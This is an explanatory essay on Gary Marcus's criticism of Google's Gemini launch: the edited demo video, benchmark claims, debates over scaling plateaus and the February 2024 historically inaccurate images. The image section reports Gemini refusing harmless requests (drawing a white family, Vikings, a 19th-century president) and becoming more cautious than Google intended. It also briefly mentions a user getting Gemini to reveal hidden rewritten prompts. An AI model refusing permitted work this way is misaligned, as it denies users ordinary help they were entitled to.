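# Gary Marcus on Google's Gemini demo video and image-generation errors

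## Who Gary Marcus is and what he said when Gemini launched

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the most persistent public critics of large language models. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Google launched its Gemini family of models on 6 December 2023, and renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

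Marcus wrote about Gemini several times in its first months. He treated Google's misleading launch video as an example of industry hype. He took historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini's image feature as evidence that current AI lacks the understanding needed for sensible guardrails, which are the training, instructions and filters that developers use to keep a model's output acceptable. His first comment, on launch day, was about how Gemini compared with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and whether the whole technology was running out of room to improve.

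### Marcus's case against language models

Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. His doctoral work at MIT dealt with errors such as "goed" for "went". He disagreed with the neural-network researchers of the 1980s, who thought they could explain such errors without mental rules. In 1998 he reported experiments in which the neural networks of the time failed to extend a general rule reliably beyond the range of their training examples. He has pressed that point ever since, as an academic, an author and the founder of two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. His best-known book on the subject is *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), written with the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom Marcus quotes in his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic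 AI*, the book argues that neural networks pick up correlations and that no amount of data will get them from there to an understanding of causes.

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, is the fullest short statement of his position before Gemini. He describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, as "fundamentally a technique for recognizing patterns". It works well when rough results are good enough and badly on cases unlike those in its training data. In one of his examples, he and Davis gave GPT-3, an ancestor of GPT-4, a story about a thirsty person with a head cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story fluently by having the person drink the mixture and die, so it evidently could not reliably predict what juice does.

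In the essay, Marcus also attacked the industry's plan to fix such errors by building bigger models and feeding them more data. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve in a regular way as they grow. Marcus objected that the models were improving at predicting words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension, and that the pattern could stop. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He wanted hybrids, now usually called neurosymbolic AI, which join neural networks to the explicit rules, variables and logic of ordinary software. He also thought the industry habitually oversold its technology.

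### What Google released

Google described Gemini 1.0 as multimodal, meaning it could take in text, images, audio and video together. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its laboratory Google DeepMind, announced three sizes in *Introducing Gemini*. Nano could run on a phone. Pro, the middle size, began to power Bard that day. Google held back Ultra, the strongest, until early 2024 for safety checks. The public could therefore try only Pro, which Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* likened to GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 was based on Google's own tests of Ultra.

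According to the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The headline result was on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Ultra scored 90.04%, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, the previous best model, and 89.8% for human experts.

However, the two models were not tested in the same way. GPT-4's figure came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt included five solved examples for the model to follow. For Ultra, Google had the model reason its way to an answer many times, for instance 32 times. If enough of the attempts agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model gave its single most likely answer without written reasoning. Google noted on its Gemini page that the prompting techniques differed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that Ultra did worse than GPT-4 with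 five solved examples, and that GPT-4 could reach about 89% with better prompting.

The margins on other text benchmarks were small. Ultra solved 32% of problems from American mathematics competitions and GPT-4 solved 30%. Mowshowitz averaged the published scores, got 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra, and joked that Google had built GPT-4.03. Gemini led more consistently outside text, setting records on all 20 multimodal benchmarks that Google tried.

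### The "hot take" and Mowshowitz's jibe

Marcus published his reaction within hours, on X and in his newsletter. In *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4*, which is only a few sentences long, he wrote that Gemini seemed to have "matched (or slightly exceeded)" GPT-4 without blowing it away. He drew two conclusions from that.

One consequence was commercial. GPT-4 was no longer unique, which Marcus called a "huge problem" for OpenAI when many customers wanted a backup supplier. (OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he had returned within days.) The other consequence was technical. Marcus asked whether language models were close to a plateau. OpenAI had not produced a GPT-5 despite having every commercial reason to do so, and if Google, with all its resources, could not get far past GPT-4 either, that "could be telling".

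The version on X opened with "thoughts & prayers" for the investors who had bought into OpenAI at an $86 billion valuation. Mowshowitz quoted it and was delighted that Marcus was faulting OpenAI both because Gemini was so good and because it was not good enough.

The commercial and technical steps in Marcus's argument do not conflict. The value of a company like OpenAI depends on its lead over rivals and on how much its product can still improve. A rival that catches up removes the lead, and if that rival is Google and it gets no further, this at least hints that further progress is hard. Both conclusions follow from the observation that the models were about equal, and they support each other, since followers catch up most easily when the leader has slowed down. Other results would have counted against Marcus. The commercial step would have failed if Gemini had been weak, because OpenAI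 would have kept its lead, and the technical step would have failed if Gemini had been far ahead of GPT-4.

The technical step rests on weak evidence, because a company that starts behind and catches up will, for a while, look like one that has reached a limit. David Manheim, in a comment that Mowshowitz also quoted, concluded more cautiously that a small lead over GPT-4 would be slight evidence that progress was not accelerating, which is a much weaker claim than a plateau. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* supported Marcus's view, suggesting, explicitly as a guess, that returns to enlarging conventional language models were diminishing. Hassabis disagreed in an interview that Platformer published on launch day, saying there was "a lot more juice" in scaling, though he also expected to need new ideas.

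The commercial step of Marcus's argument has partly held up. By April 2024 he counted five to seven models on a par with GPT-4. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that prices had fallen and competition had grown while profits "remain elusive". But OpenAI's valuation rose after he offered prayers for its investors. In August 2025 he asked whether the company could sustain a valuation of $300 billion to $500 billion, several times what those investors had paid, and in the 2026 piece he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

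### What became of the plateau

In April 2024, four months after the Gemini post, Marcus turned his question into something closer to a claim in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models, which rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely rose to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just updated. He called the plot "tentative evidence" and acknowledged that scores on any test with a maximum of 100% flatten near the top. He therefore added scores on Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players. He again found a large improvement with GPT-4 and a modest one after it.

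Tentative was the right word, because only thirteen months had passed since GPT-4, whereas OpenAI had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Turbo was also, as its name indicates, a revision of GPT-4. Marcus suspected that it was a failed GPT-5, which would have made the comparison fairer, but he offered no proof. In the post he also called GPT-4 "vastly better" than GPT-3, which is awkward for his earlier warning, because GPT-4 came out a year after he had suggested in the Nautilus essay that diminishing returns might already have begun. Even so, by July 2024 he was predicting in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI would "soon flame out".

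GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and disappointed many users, and Marcus responded with an essay that reads like a victory speech. *GPT-5* calls the model "just the latest incremental advance", barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the previous month, and worse than it on one reasoning benchmark. He granted that it was "not a terrible model" and that it got several of his first questions right. His deeper argument was about distribution shift, the drop in performance when a system meets cases unlike its training data. He cited a new study from Arizona State University in which the step-by-step reasoning of language models broke down outside the range of their training, much as his networks had in 1998. He also explained what he now meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This claim is easier to defend than a claim that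 progress has plateaued, but it is also much harder to refute, since almost any technology will be stuck on some dimension.

The essay was a poor guide to the following year. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates a turning point in AI-assisted programming to only three months after the essay, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. It quotes the developer Simon Willison, who thought the new models had crossed a line beyond which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up".

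AI progress may have slowed in 2024, but there was no general plateau, and major results in mathematics followed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede criticize proofs that no human can follow, but the results they list are striking. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Four months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published hundreds more results. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

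### Tools or scale

Marcus disputes the cause of the progress, not the progress itself. In a May 2026 post on X, Marcus (2026) complained that people misremember the Nautilus essay, which he said had argued only that scaling "pure" language models would not lead to human-level general intelligence and that symbolic tools would also be needed. He is half right, since the essay does argue at length for hybrids and he did not invent the point afterwards. But it also suggested that returns might already be diminishing, and he kept coming back to that claim in 2023 and 2024.

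His evidence for the new reading is that the best systems are no longer language models alone. Since 2023 OpenAI's models have been able to write a small program, run it and use the result, and Marcus counts the programming language as a symbolic component. In the July 2025 essay he cited xAI's results for Grok 4 on a hard exam, where extra computing power alone gave smaller and smaller gains but access to tools raised the score sharply. He made the argument most boldly in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an April 2026 essay about Claude Code, the Anthropic program that lets Claude write and run software. Leaked source code had shown a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and that scaling had nothing to do with it.

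He has a point about tools, but his inference goes too far. Anthropic had released Claude Code months before November 2025. According to Fowler and Willison, the change that month was in the model inside it. If-then rules are as old as programming, and on their own they never wrote software on request. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on learning by trial and reward, told Nature that adding hand-built symbolic parts is "probably a mistake" because general methods that learn have tended to work better, according to Scientific American.

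Showing that size did not cause the progress would not show that symbols did. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) relays a figure that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 computing operations in training, and one commentator took this as a sign that better software was driving progress. But better software includes better ways of training a neural network, which did not come from Marcus's programme.

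In his latest reply, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (22 November 2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but lists reasons not to generalise from it. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but turned out to have few other uses.

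Some of these points are already out of date. Marcus criticized the proof for being 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge soon admitted that the number was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. The point about human guidance applies to this proof but not to the year as a whole. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt.

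Marcus's point about checking is stronger. A model can try an enormous number of arguments if a machine can immediately identify the ones that fail, and this is much more feasible in mathematics than in medicine or business. Code can similarly be run against tests, and programming is the other field in which the advance was so sudden.

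## The edited demo video and Marcus's charge of hype

Along with the benchmark scores, Google released a six-minute demo video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". A pair of hands draws, plays games and does magic tricks on a table while a person talks to Gemini, and a computer voice replies almost at once. Gemini comments on a drawing as it grows from a squiggle into a duck, greets a blue toy duck with "What the quack!" and tracks a ball of paper under moving cups. Sundar Pichai recommended the video on X as the best way to understand what Gemini could do, according to *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* in Tom's Hardware. The video had a million views within about a day.

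Google filmed the hands, picked still frames from the footage and gave them to Gemini with typed prompts. Someone then read the prompts aloud for the soundtrack, so the spoken conversation never took place. Google also shortened Gemini's answers and the delay before each one. TechCrunch called the video fake but accepted that Gemini did seem to have generated the responses. Still, viewers had good reason to think that Gemini could follow a moving scene, understand speech and notice unprompted when something worth mentioning happened. Google's method tested none of those abilities, since Gemini received typed prompts and still frames that people had chosen.

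### The prompts behind the scenes

Google published its method the same day in a post for developers. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) gives the prompts and answers for several scenes, and they differ from the video in more than speed.

In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures, and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In the post, Chen first shows Gemini each gesture on its own. Gemini describes the open hand correctly, mistakes the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and reads the two extended fingers as the number two. It names the game only when Chen presents all three pictures together and asks, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." The early mistakes are forgivable, because a fist in a single photograph could mean many things. But the scene is impressive only if Gemini works out by itself that the gestures belong together, and Chen had already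 grouped them and hinted that they were a game.

Another scene shows drawings of the Sun, Saturn and the Earth on sticky notes, in that order. The voice in the video asks only whether the order is correct, but the typed prompt added, "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Gemini answered that the correct order was Sun, Earth, Saturn. The added sentence specified the kind of order the questioner meant, which could otherwise as easily have been size, so Gemini needed only to recognise three drawings and recall some elementary astronomy. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, later posted a run without the hint about distance. According to TechCrunch, that prompt told Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects.

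The cup game involved the most preparation. In the video, Gemini seems to follow the ball by watching the cups move. Chen instead split the game into turns and numbered the positions 1 to 3 from the left. The ball began in cup 3, which the prompt listed as "empty, empty, ball". Chen then gave Gemini pictures of two turns with the answers filled in. Cups 2 and 3 changed places in the first, which put the ball in cup 2, and cups 1 and 2 changed places in the second, which put it in cup 1. Giving a model solved examples like these is called few-shot prompting, and it was also used to get GPT-4's score on MMLU. Chen left the answer blank only on the third turn, and Gemini correctly replied that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and that the ball was in cup 3.

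Chen presented this as generalising to a swap that Gemini had not seen. Gemini may have generalised, but one round is a poor test. Three cups allow only three swaps, and the worked examples had used two of them, so a model could have named the correct pair by elimination. The ball also finished where it had started, so copying the opening line would have given the right position. The ball moves on every turn, so the round doesn't test whether Gemini would leave it in place when two empty cups are swapped. Chen admitted that Gemini did not always succeed and sometimes made mistakes on swaps of that kind.

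The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* picked out a scene with a world map in which the video wrongly credits Gemini with inventing a game. The person asks Gemini to come up with a game, and Gemini appears to invent one in which the player points to a country that fits a clue. In Chen's post, Google's prompt explains the whole game and includes a sample round with a wrong guess and a right one. Gemini then wrote a clue about kangaroos and koalas and correctly judged whether a finger was pointing at Australia, which was a respectable result for 2023.

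### Olson's report and Google's defence

Few viewers would have found any of this, because the link to Chen's post was in the video's YouTube description, below the "more" button. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, first reported the discrepancy, and Google confirmed to her that it had made the demo by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". In *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, Olson (2023) called the video "a feat in spin" and argued that Google was still chasing OpenAI. Outsiders could not settle the matter by trying the scenes themselves, because Understanding AI had found that the new Bard took only text prompts at launch, and the video did not identify which size of Gemini had produced the answers.

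Google first defended the video by pointing to its disclosures. A caption at the start reads "Sequences shortened throughout", and Google acknowledged in the description that it had reduced the delay and trimmed Gemini's answers. Both statements are true but misleading, because they imply that a longer conversation took place.

Vinyals insisted on X that the prompts and outputs were real. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) also quotes him as saying that the video showed what experiences built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". By saying "could", he conceded most of the criticism. TechCrunch noted that nobody would have minded if the video had opened with a statement that it was a stylised version of tests by Google's researchers.

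Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, conceded less, telling a Fortune conference on 11 December that the video was "completely real" and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). This is hard to reconcile with Chen's post, where the prompts for the planets and the map differ from the ones the audience hears. Vinyals showed that some of the short prompts worked as well as the long ones, according to TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, so Google may have tried both versions. Even so, "completely real" is a strange description of the video, because it presents a spoken exchange and nobody spoke to the model. Some Google employees criticised the video internally, and others joked about it.

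A Tom's Hardware reader offered a better defence than Google's executives did. The reader argued that Google had left out only the software that transcribes speech and captures images from video, and that Gemini had still done the reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of the stills and the typing, but not of the hints, the worked examples or the borrowed game, because those made the reasoning easier.

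### Marcus's account

Marcus did not mention the video in his launch-day post. His fullest known treatment of it is in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), in a chapter about how technology companies manipulate public opinion. Fortune published an extract that September. In the extract, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus (2024) quotes some of the excited reactions on X, including one from a person who imagined Gemini 2.0 contributing to a board meeting within about a year. He credits "more skeptical journalists such as Parmy Olson" with finding that the video was misleading. He writes that no product like the one Google seemed to be showing existed, and that "the whole thing was a mirage".

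Marcus is right about the main facts but gets the order of events wrong. Chen's blog post came out with the video, but Marcus writes that Google "ultimately conceded" the truth in it, as if under pressure. The timing is partly to Google's credit, because the company did not hide its method from anyone who looked. It also means Google knew on the day of release how different the video was from the tests.

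Marcus saw the video as one instance of a standard sales technique. His other example is a film OpenAI released in October 2019, in which a robot hand solves a Rubik's Cube. Marcus read the accompanying paper and was "appalled by a kind of bait-and-switch". By his account, others had worked out how to compute the moves years earlier, and OpenAI's contribution was controlling the hand. The cube also had Bluetooth sensors inside. The press imagined a revolution in robotics, but OpenAI closed the project within a couple of years. Marcus was still complaining about selective demos in his August 2025 essay on GPT-5.

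In both cases a company let a striking video circulate widely and put the qualifications where few people would read them. But even on Marcus's description, OpenAI's robot did turn the cube, though the public credited it for the wrong part of the task, whereas Google's video showed an interaction that had not occurred. In that respect the Gemini video was worse, and Marcus could have emphasised the difference more.

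### Did the video move the share price?

Marcus also writes that Google's share price "briefly jumped 5 percent based on the video". The figure is about right. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 5.3% higher on Thursday 7 December, the day after the launch. The rise added more than $87 billion to the company's value, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023).

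The cause is much less clear. As its headline indicates, Bloomberg credited the release of the model, which had eased worries that Google was falling behind. The analysts in Fox Business' *Alphabet soars as Wall Street cheers arrival of AI model Gemini* gave similar reasons. J.P. Morgan's analysts liked the range of model sizes, which could help with the high cost of running AI, and Macquarie's analysts thought that a model better than GPT-4 could attract users and developers. The article mentions the video in one sentence. Technology shares in general also did well that day. The Nasdaq index rose 1.4%, according to RTHK (2023), and the chipmaker AMD gained almost 10% after presenting a new AI chip.

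Some evidence supports Marcus. Investors do pay attention to Google's demonstrations. In February 2023, Alphabet lost nearly $100 billion in value after Bard gave inaccurate information in a promotional video and a company event disappointed. Lahiri (2023), in *What's Going On With Google Parent Alphabet Stock Friday?*, reported that the shares were trading lower on 8 December and attributed the fall to the revelations about the Gemini video. If that is correct, the video had probably contributed to the earlier rise. However, shares often fall after a large gain, and nobody has separated the effect of the video from that of the benchmark scores, the three models and the rally. Marcus's phrase "based on the video" therefore goes beyond the evidence, which supports only the claim that the price rose after a launch in which the video played a prominent part.

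### The advertising inquiry

Only the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, formally scrutinized the video. As part of its routine monitoring, it asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it would no longer appear in searches, and to show it only alongside the post about how it was made. The division announced this on 12 September 2024 in BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini Capabilities* (2024).

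The division did not rule on whether the video was deceptive, so neither Marcus nor Google can cite the case as settling that question. When enforcing compliance, the division will treat the claims as though it had recommended that Google drop them. Google was "pleased to accept" the outcome. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the division was not worried that people who saw the video next to the explanation would be misled. The remedy does match the main complaint, since Google had to put the explanation where viewers would see it, nine months after the launch.

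### When real-time conversation arrived

The word "mirage" suggests not only that the video was dishonest but that the capability it showed did not exist. Within a week, by 12 December 2023, the YouTube channel Greg Technology had begun to complicate that second idea by releasing a remake of the demo that used GPT-4 and a live camera. The remake was less polished than Google's video, but the model really was answering spoken questions about the live footage. A Tom's Guide reporter installed the code on a laptop and found that it recognised hand gestures, a glass coffee cup and a book, including the title and author (*YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video*).

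Another developer, Julien De Luca, joined a series of stills into a single picture for GPT-4. According to Geeky Gadgets, De Luca had to adjust the instructions repeatedly before the model treated the picture as video, because at first its answers kept referring to strips and grids. These rebuilds were embarrassing for Google. They also count against Marcus's statement that "nothing like" the apparent product existed, because a hobbyist could assemble a crude version from a rival's model and ordinary software, even though Google had no such product.

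Google itself took longer to build such a system. Four months after the launch, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* described the scenes in the video as "still nowhere close to reality". In May 2024 Google showed a prototype assistant that could talk about its surroundings, and this time it said it had filmed the demonstrations in real time and in continuous takes. According to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, the prototype continuously encodes video frames, combines them with the user's speech into a timeline of events, and stores information for quick recall. Reporters at Google's conference could try it with a camera pointing down at a table, much as in the 2023 video, and PhoneArena found it more impressive in person than on film. When Fortune printed Marcus's passage four months later, the public still could not use such a system, but a working prototype existed.

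Developers got access to Gemini 2.0's live interface in December 2024. It streams sound and video to the model, lets the user interrupt, and starts to respond in 600 milliseconds, according to Solovyev and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 2.0*. Simon Willison used it to hold a conversation about objects in front of an iPhone camera. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT the same week. Willison (2024) told ChatGPT the names of some chickens, and it could identify each of them later in the conversation.

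Google had promised that Gemini Live, its app's voice mode, would get camera input in 2024, but the rollout to ordinary users began only in March 2025 (Sheth, 2025, *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*). The feature became free for nearly all Android users in April, and iPhone users began to receive it in May. After the video, developers therefore waited about a year for a product they could use, and everyone else waited at least fifteen months.

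Even the live version works from stills. *Gemini Live API overview* lists the video input format as JPEG images at one frame per second. This partly vindicates the Tom's Hardware reader, since the use of stills was never the real problem. Unlike in the demo, the software now captures the frames without a person choosing the useful ones, and the model has to answer fast enough to keep up with speech.

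The word "mirage" thus fairly described what Google was offering in December 2023, but not what followed. The Rubik's Cube comparison also fails here, because OpenAI abandoned its robot hand, whereas Google turned most of what it had staged into a free feature on phones. Marcus's broader warning still applies to people who had to make decisions in the meantime. A developer who chose Google over OpenAI because of the video would have been paying for something that Google could not deliver for another year.

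In March 2026, more than two years after the video, Google's models still could not follow its cup game. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested models on videos in which a ball sits under one of several shuffled cups, and all performed close to random guessing. Some reported only that the cups were being shuffled. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to write out the sequence of swaps, as in Chen's post, but models that attempted this mixed up the moving cups or described swaps that had not happened.

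## The February 2024 image errors and Marcus's explanation

In early February 2024, two months after the demo video, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. By the third week of the month, users were sharing its historical images on X, some as jokes and others as proof of a political agenda. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

The row began when a former Google employee complained on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman" had produced mostly or only people of colour. Other users, many of them on the political right, then asked for popes, Vikings and the American founding fathers. In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Marcus described dozens of pictures of popes, hardly any of them real, and the wrong crew for Apollo 11, the first Moon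 landing.

In a 21 February article for The Verge, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson confirmed some of the errors. Asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini produced what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. It described its pictures of a US senator from the 1800s as "diverse", and they seemed to include Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But when Robertson asked for the founding fathers, almost all came out as white men.

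Asking Gemini for historical accuracy did not reliably help. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows that Gemini produced inaccurate images when asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". A user quoted by Fortune (2024) found that asking for more accurate images of the founding fathers produced less accurate ones.

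Gemini also refused many harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. It told one user that it could not draw a white family because it could not "specify ethnicity or race", but offered pictures celebrating Native Americans and Asians, according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. It would not show Robertson an American president from the 1800s, and it refused to draw Vikings for one Verge reporter but not for another.

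Google admitted to "inaccuracies" on 21 February and announced the pause the next day. On 23 February it published an explanation, which AP called partial. In early March, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin conceded that the company had "definitely messed up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*).

### From request to picture

Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) explains that Gemini added its own interpretation to the user's request and sent the new wording to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns text into images. Users did not normally see this step, called prompt rewriting. About two weeks before the pause, AI specialist Peter Gostev found a way to make Gemini reveal the rewritten prompts. They contained added mentions of different ethnicities, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing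 Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*.

The most detailed account comes from Mike Solana, an entrepreneur and hostile critic who interviewed unnamed Google employees. Solana writes in *Google's Culture of Fear* that Gemini passed each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. This model was trained on examples that another model had generated from pages of instructions about diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then checked the new prompts against ordinary safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too.

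Google had a reason to intervene, because image models reproduce stereotypes without correction. Brookings cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the model Stable Diffusion usually drew chief executives as white men and rarely drew women as doctors or judges. Early prototypes of Gemini's image generator also produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025). OpenAI had started using the same remedy in July 2022, adding hidden words such as "Black" or "female" to image prompts. It said it did so only when the user had not specified race or gender, as in a request for a "firefighter".

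In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. The first problem accounts for the soldiers and senators, and the second for the refusals. Raghavan did not say how the caution had developed or why Google's testing had missed both problems.

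### "Lousy software"

Marcus wrote his post while the errors were still easy to reproduce. He begins with his tweet from Christmas Day 2022, which made fun of the original ChatGPT's "shoddy guardrails and feeble comprehension". The comedian John Oliver later showed the tweet on television. Marcus writes that overactive guardrails were still a problem after billions of dollars and several bigger models. He thought Google's patch was much like the one he had run into a year earlier, when he asked ChatGPT about Jewish presidents. If Google and OpenAI made the same kind of mistake, Google's politics are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

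Marcus therefore disagrees with Solana, who had just called Google's AI an "Anti-white Lunatic". Marcus thinks it is "just lousy software". He approves of what Google was trying to do, however ineptly, because researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Sasha Luccioni had shown that computer-generated images often include too few people from minorities.

Marcus gives two reasons why it is hard for image models to be both culturally sensitive and historically accurate. One is their training data. Society used to exclude many people from many jobs, so older material is full of white male doctors. Models learn from old films and recent photographs mixed together, so they cannot infer what a representative picture of today would look like. He agrees with Solana on one point, that outsiders don't know what the models learned from or which hidden prompts alter users' requests, and he calls more transparency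 "essential".

The other reason Marcus gives is that the AI lacks intelligence. He says a sensible system would show different people for "CEOs from the 1950s" and "CEOs from the present". It would distinguish a historical question about the crew of Apollo 11 from a request for pictures of current astronauts. It would also distinguish requests for real photographs from requests for invented characters, such as people in an advertisement, and would ask the user if the request was unclear. Marcus writes that "current AI just ain't that smart". He says some things about AI had grown exponentially, but its common-sense understanding of history, culture and human values had not. He expected Google to patch some of the examples soon, but thought the underlying problem was unlikely to get much better "anytime soon".

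The training data explains why Google intervened, but not why the intervention went wrong. An image model that has learned mostly from old pictures will tend to draw German soldiers of 1943 as white men, which is correct. Marcus's argument and forecast therefore both depend on his claim that the models lack understanding. Google could add an exception for history in a few weeks if it had merely forgotten one, but if no model could identify historical requests, every patch would fail on the next unfamiliar case.

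### Policy, timidity or haste

Others blamed Google rather than the technology. Baker (2024), in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, argued that the pictures were "entirely deliberate efforts" to give users what Google thought they should want, not errors. Solana's first article, in Pirate Wires (2024), likewise blamed what Google had trained the AI to do. In July 2025 President Trump made this the official US view in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Without naming Google, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity ahead of accuracy. It attributes the refusal to celebrate white people's achievements to "another" model, although Fox Business had reported the same behaviour from Gemini.

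Google rewrote prompts on purpose, but there is little evidence that it wanted pictures of Asian soldiers in Hitler's army. Even before the pause, Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, said that historical subjects needed more nuance and that Google would adjust the system for them. Baker also accuses Google of "incompetence", which fits badly with the idea that it got the pictures it wanted.

Still, calling the errors "just lousy software" understates Google's responsibility. Random faults would have changed the pictures in all directions, but most of these reduced the number of white people, and the requests Gemini reportedly refused were also for white people. This happened because Google had tuned the system in that direction. Solana is right about the direction of the bias, even if Marcus is right that nobody needed to dislike white people to produce it.

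Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of "abject timidity", meaning that it distorted history because it was afraid of bad press. He changed his mind within days, after users found Gemini giving one-sided or absurd answers in text. One answer was that it was hard to decide whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson thought this was too outspoken to be timid, and blamed a corporate culture in which employees felt obliged to tell users what to believe. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, heard much the same from former employees. Such a culture might explain why nobody at Google objected, but general complaints about a workplace are weak evidence of how one feature failed.

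Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist who had exposed the demo video, blamed the errors on haste. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, similarly said in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that the problem was "solvable" with a lot of work, but he thought Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it in the time they had. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in Time that the developers had applied one approach to every request instead of planning for foreseeable uses such as historical pictures.

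The historical requests were foreseeable. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Thompson quotes, pointed out that Vikings are "the base case, not an edge case" for a feature that draws groups of people. According to Solana's sources, the team received a warning about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google released the feature knowing about the fault, and better testing alone would not have prevented the controversy.

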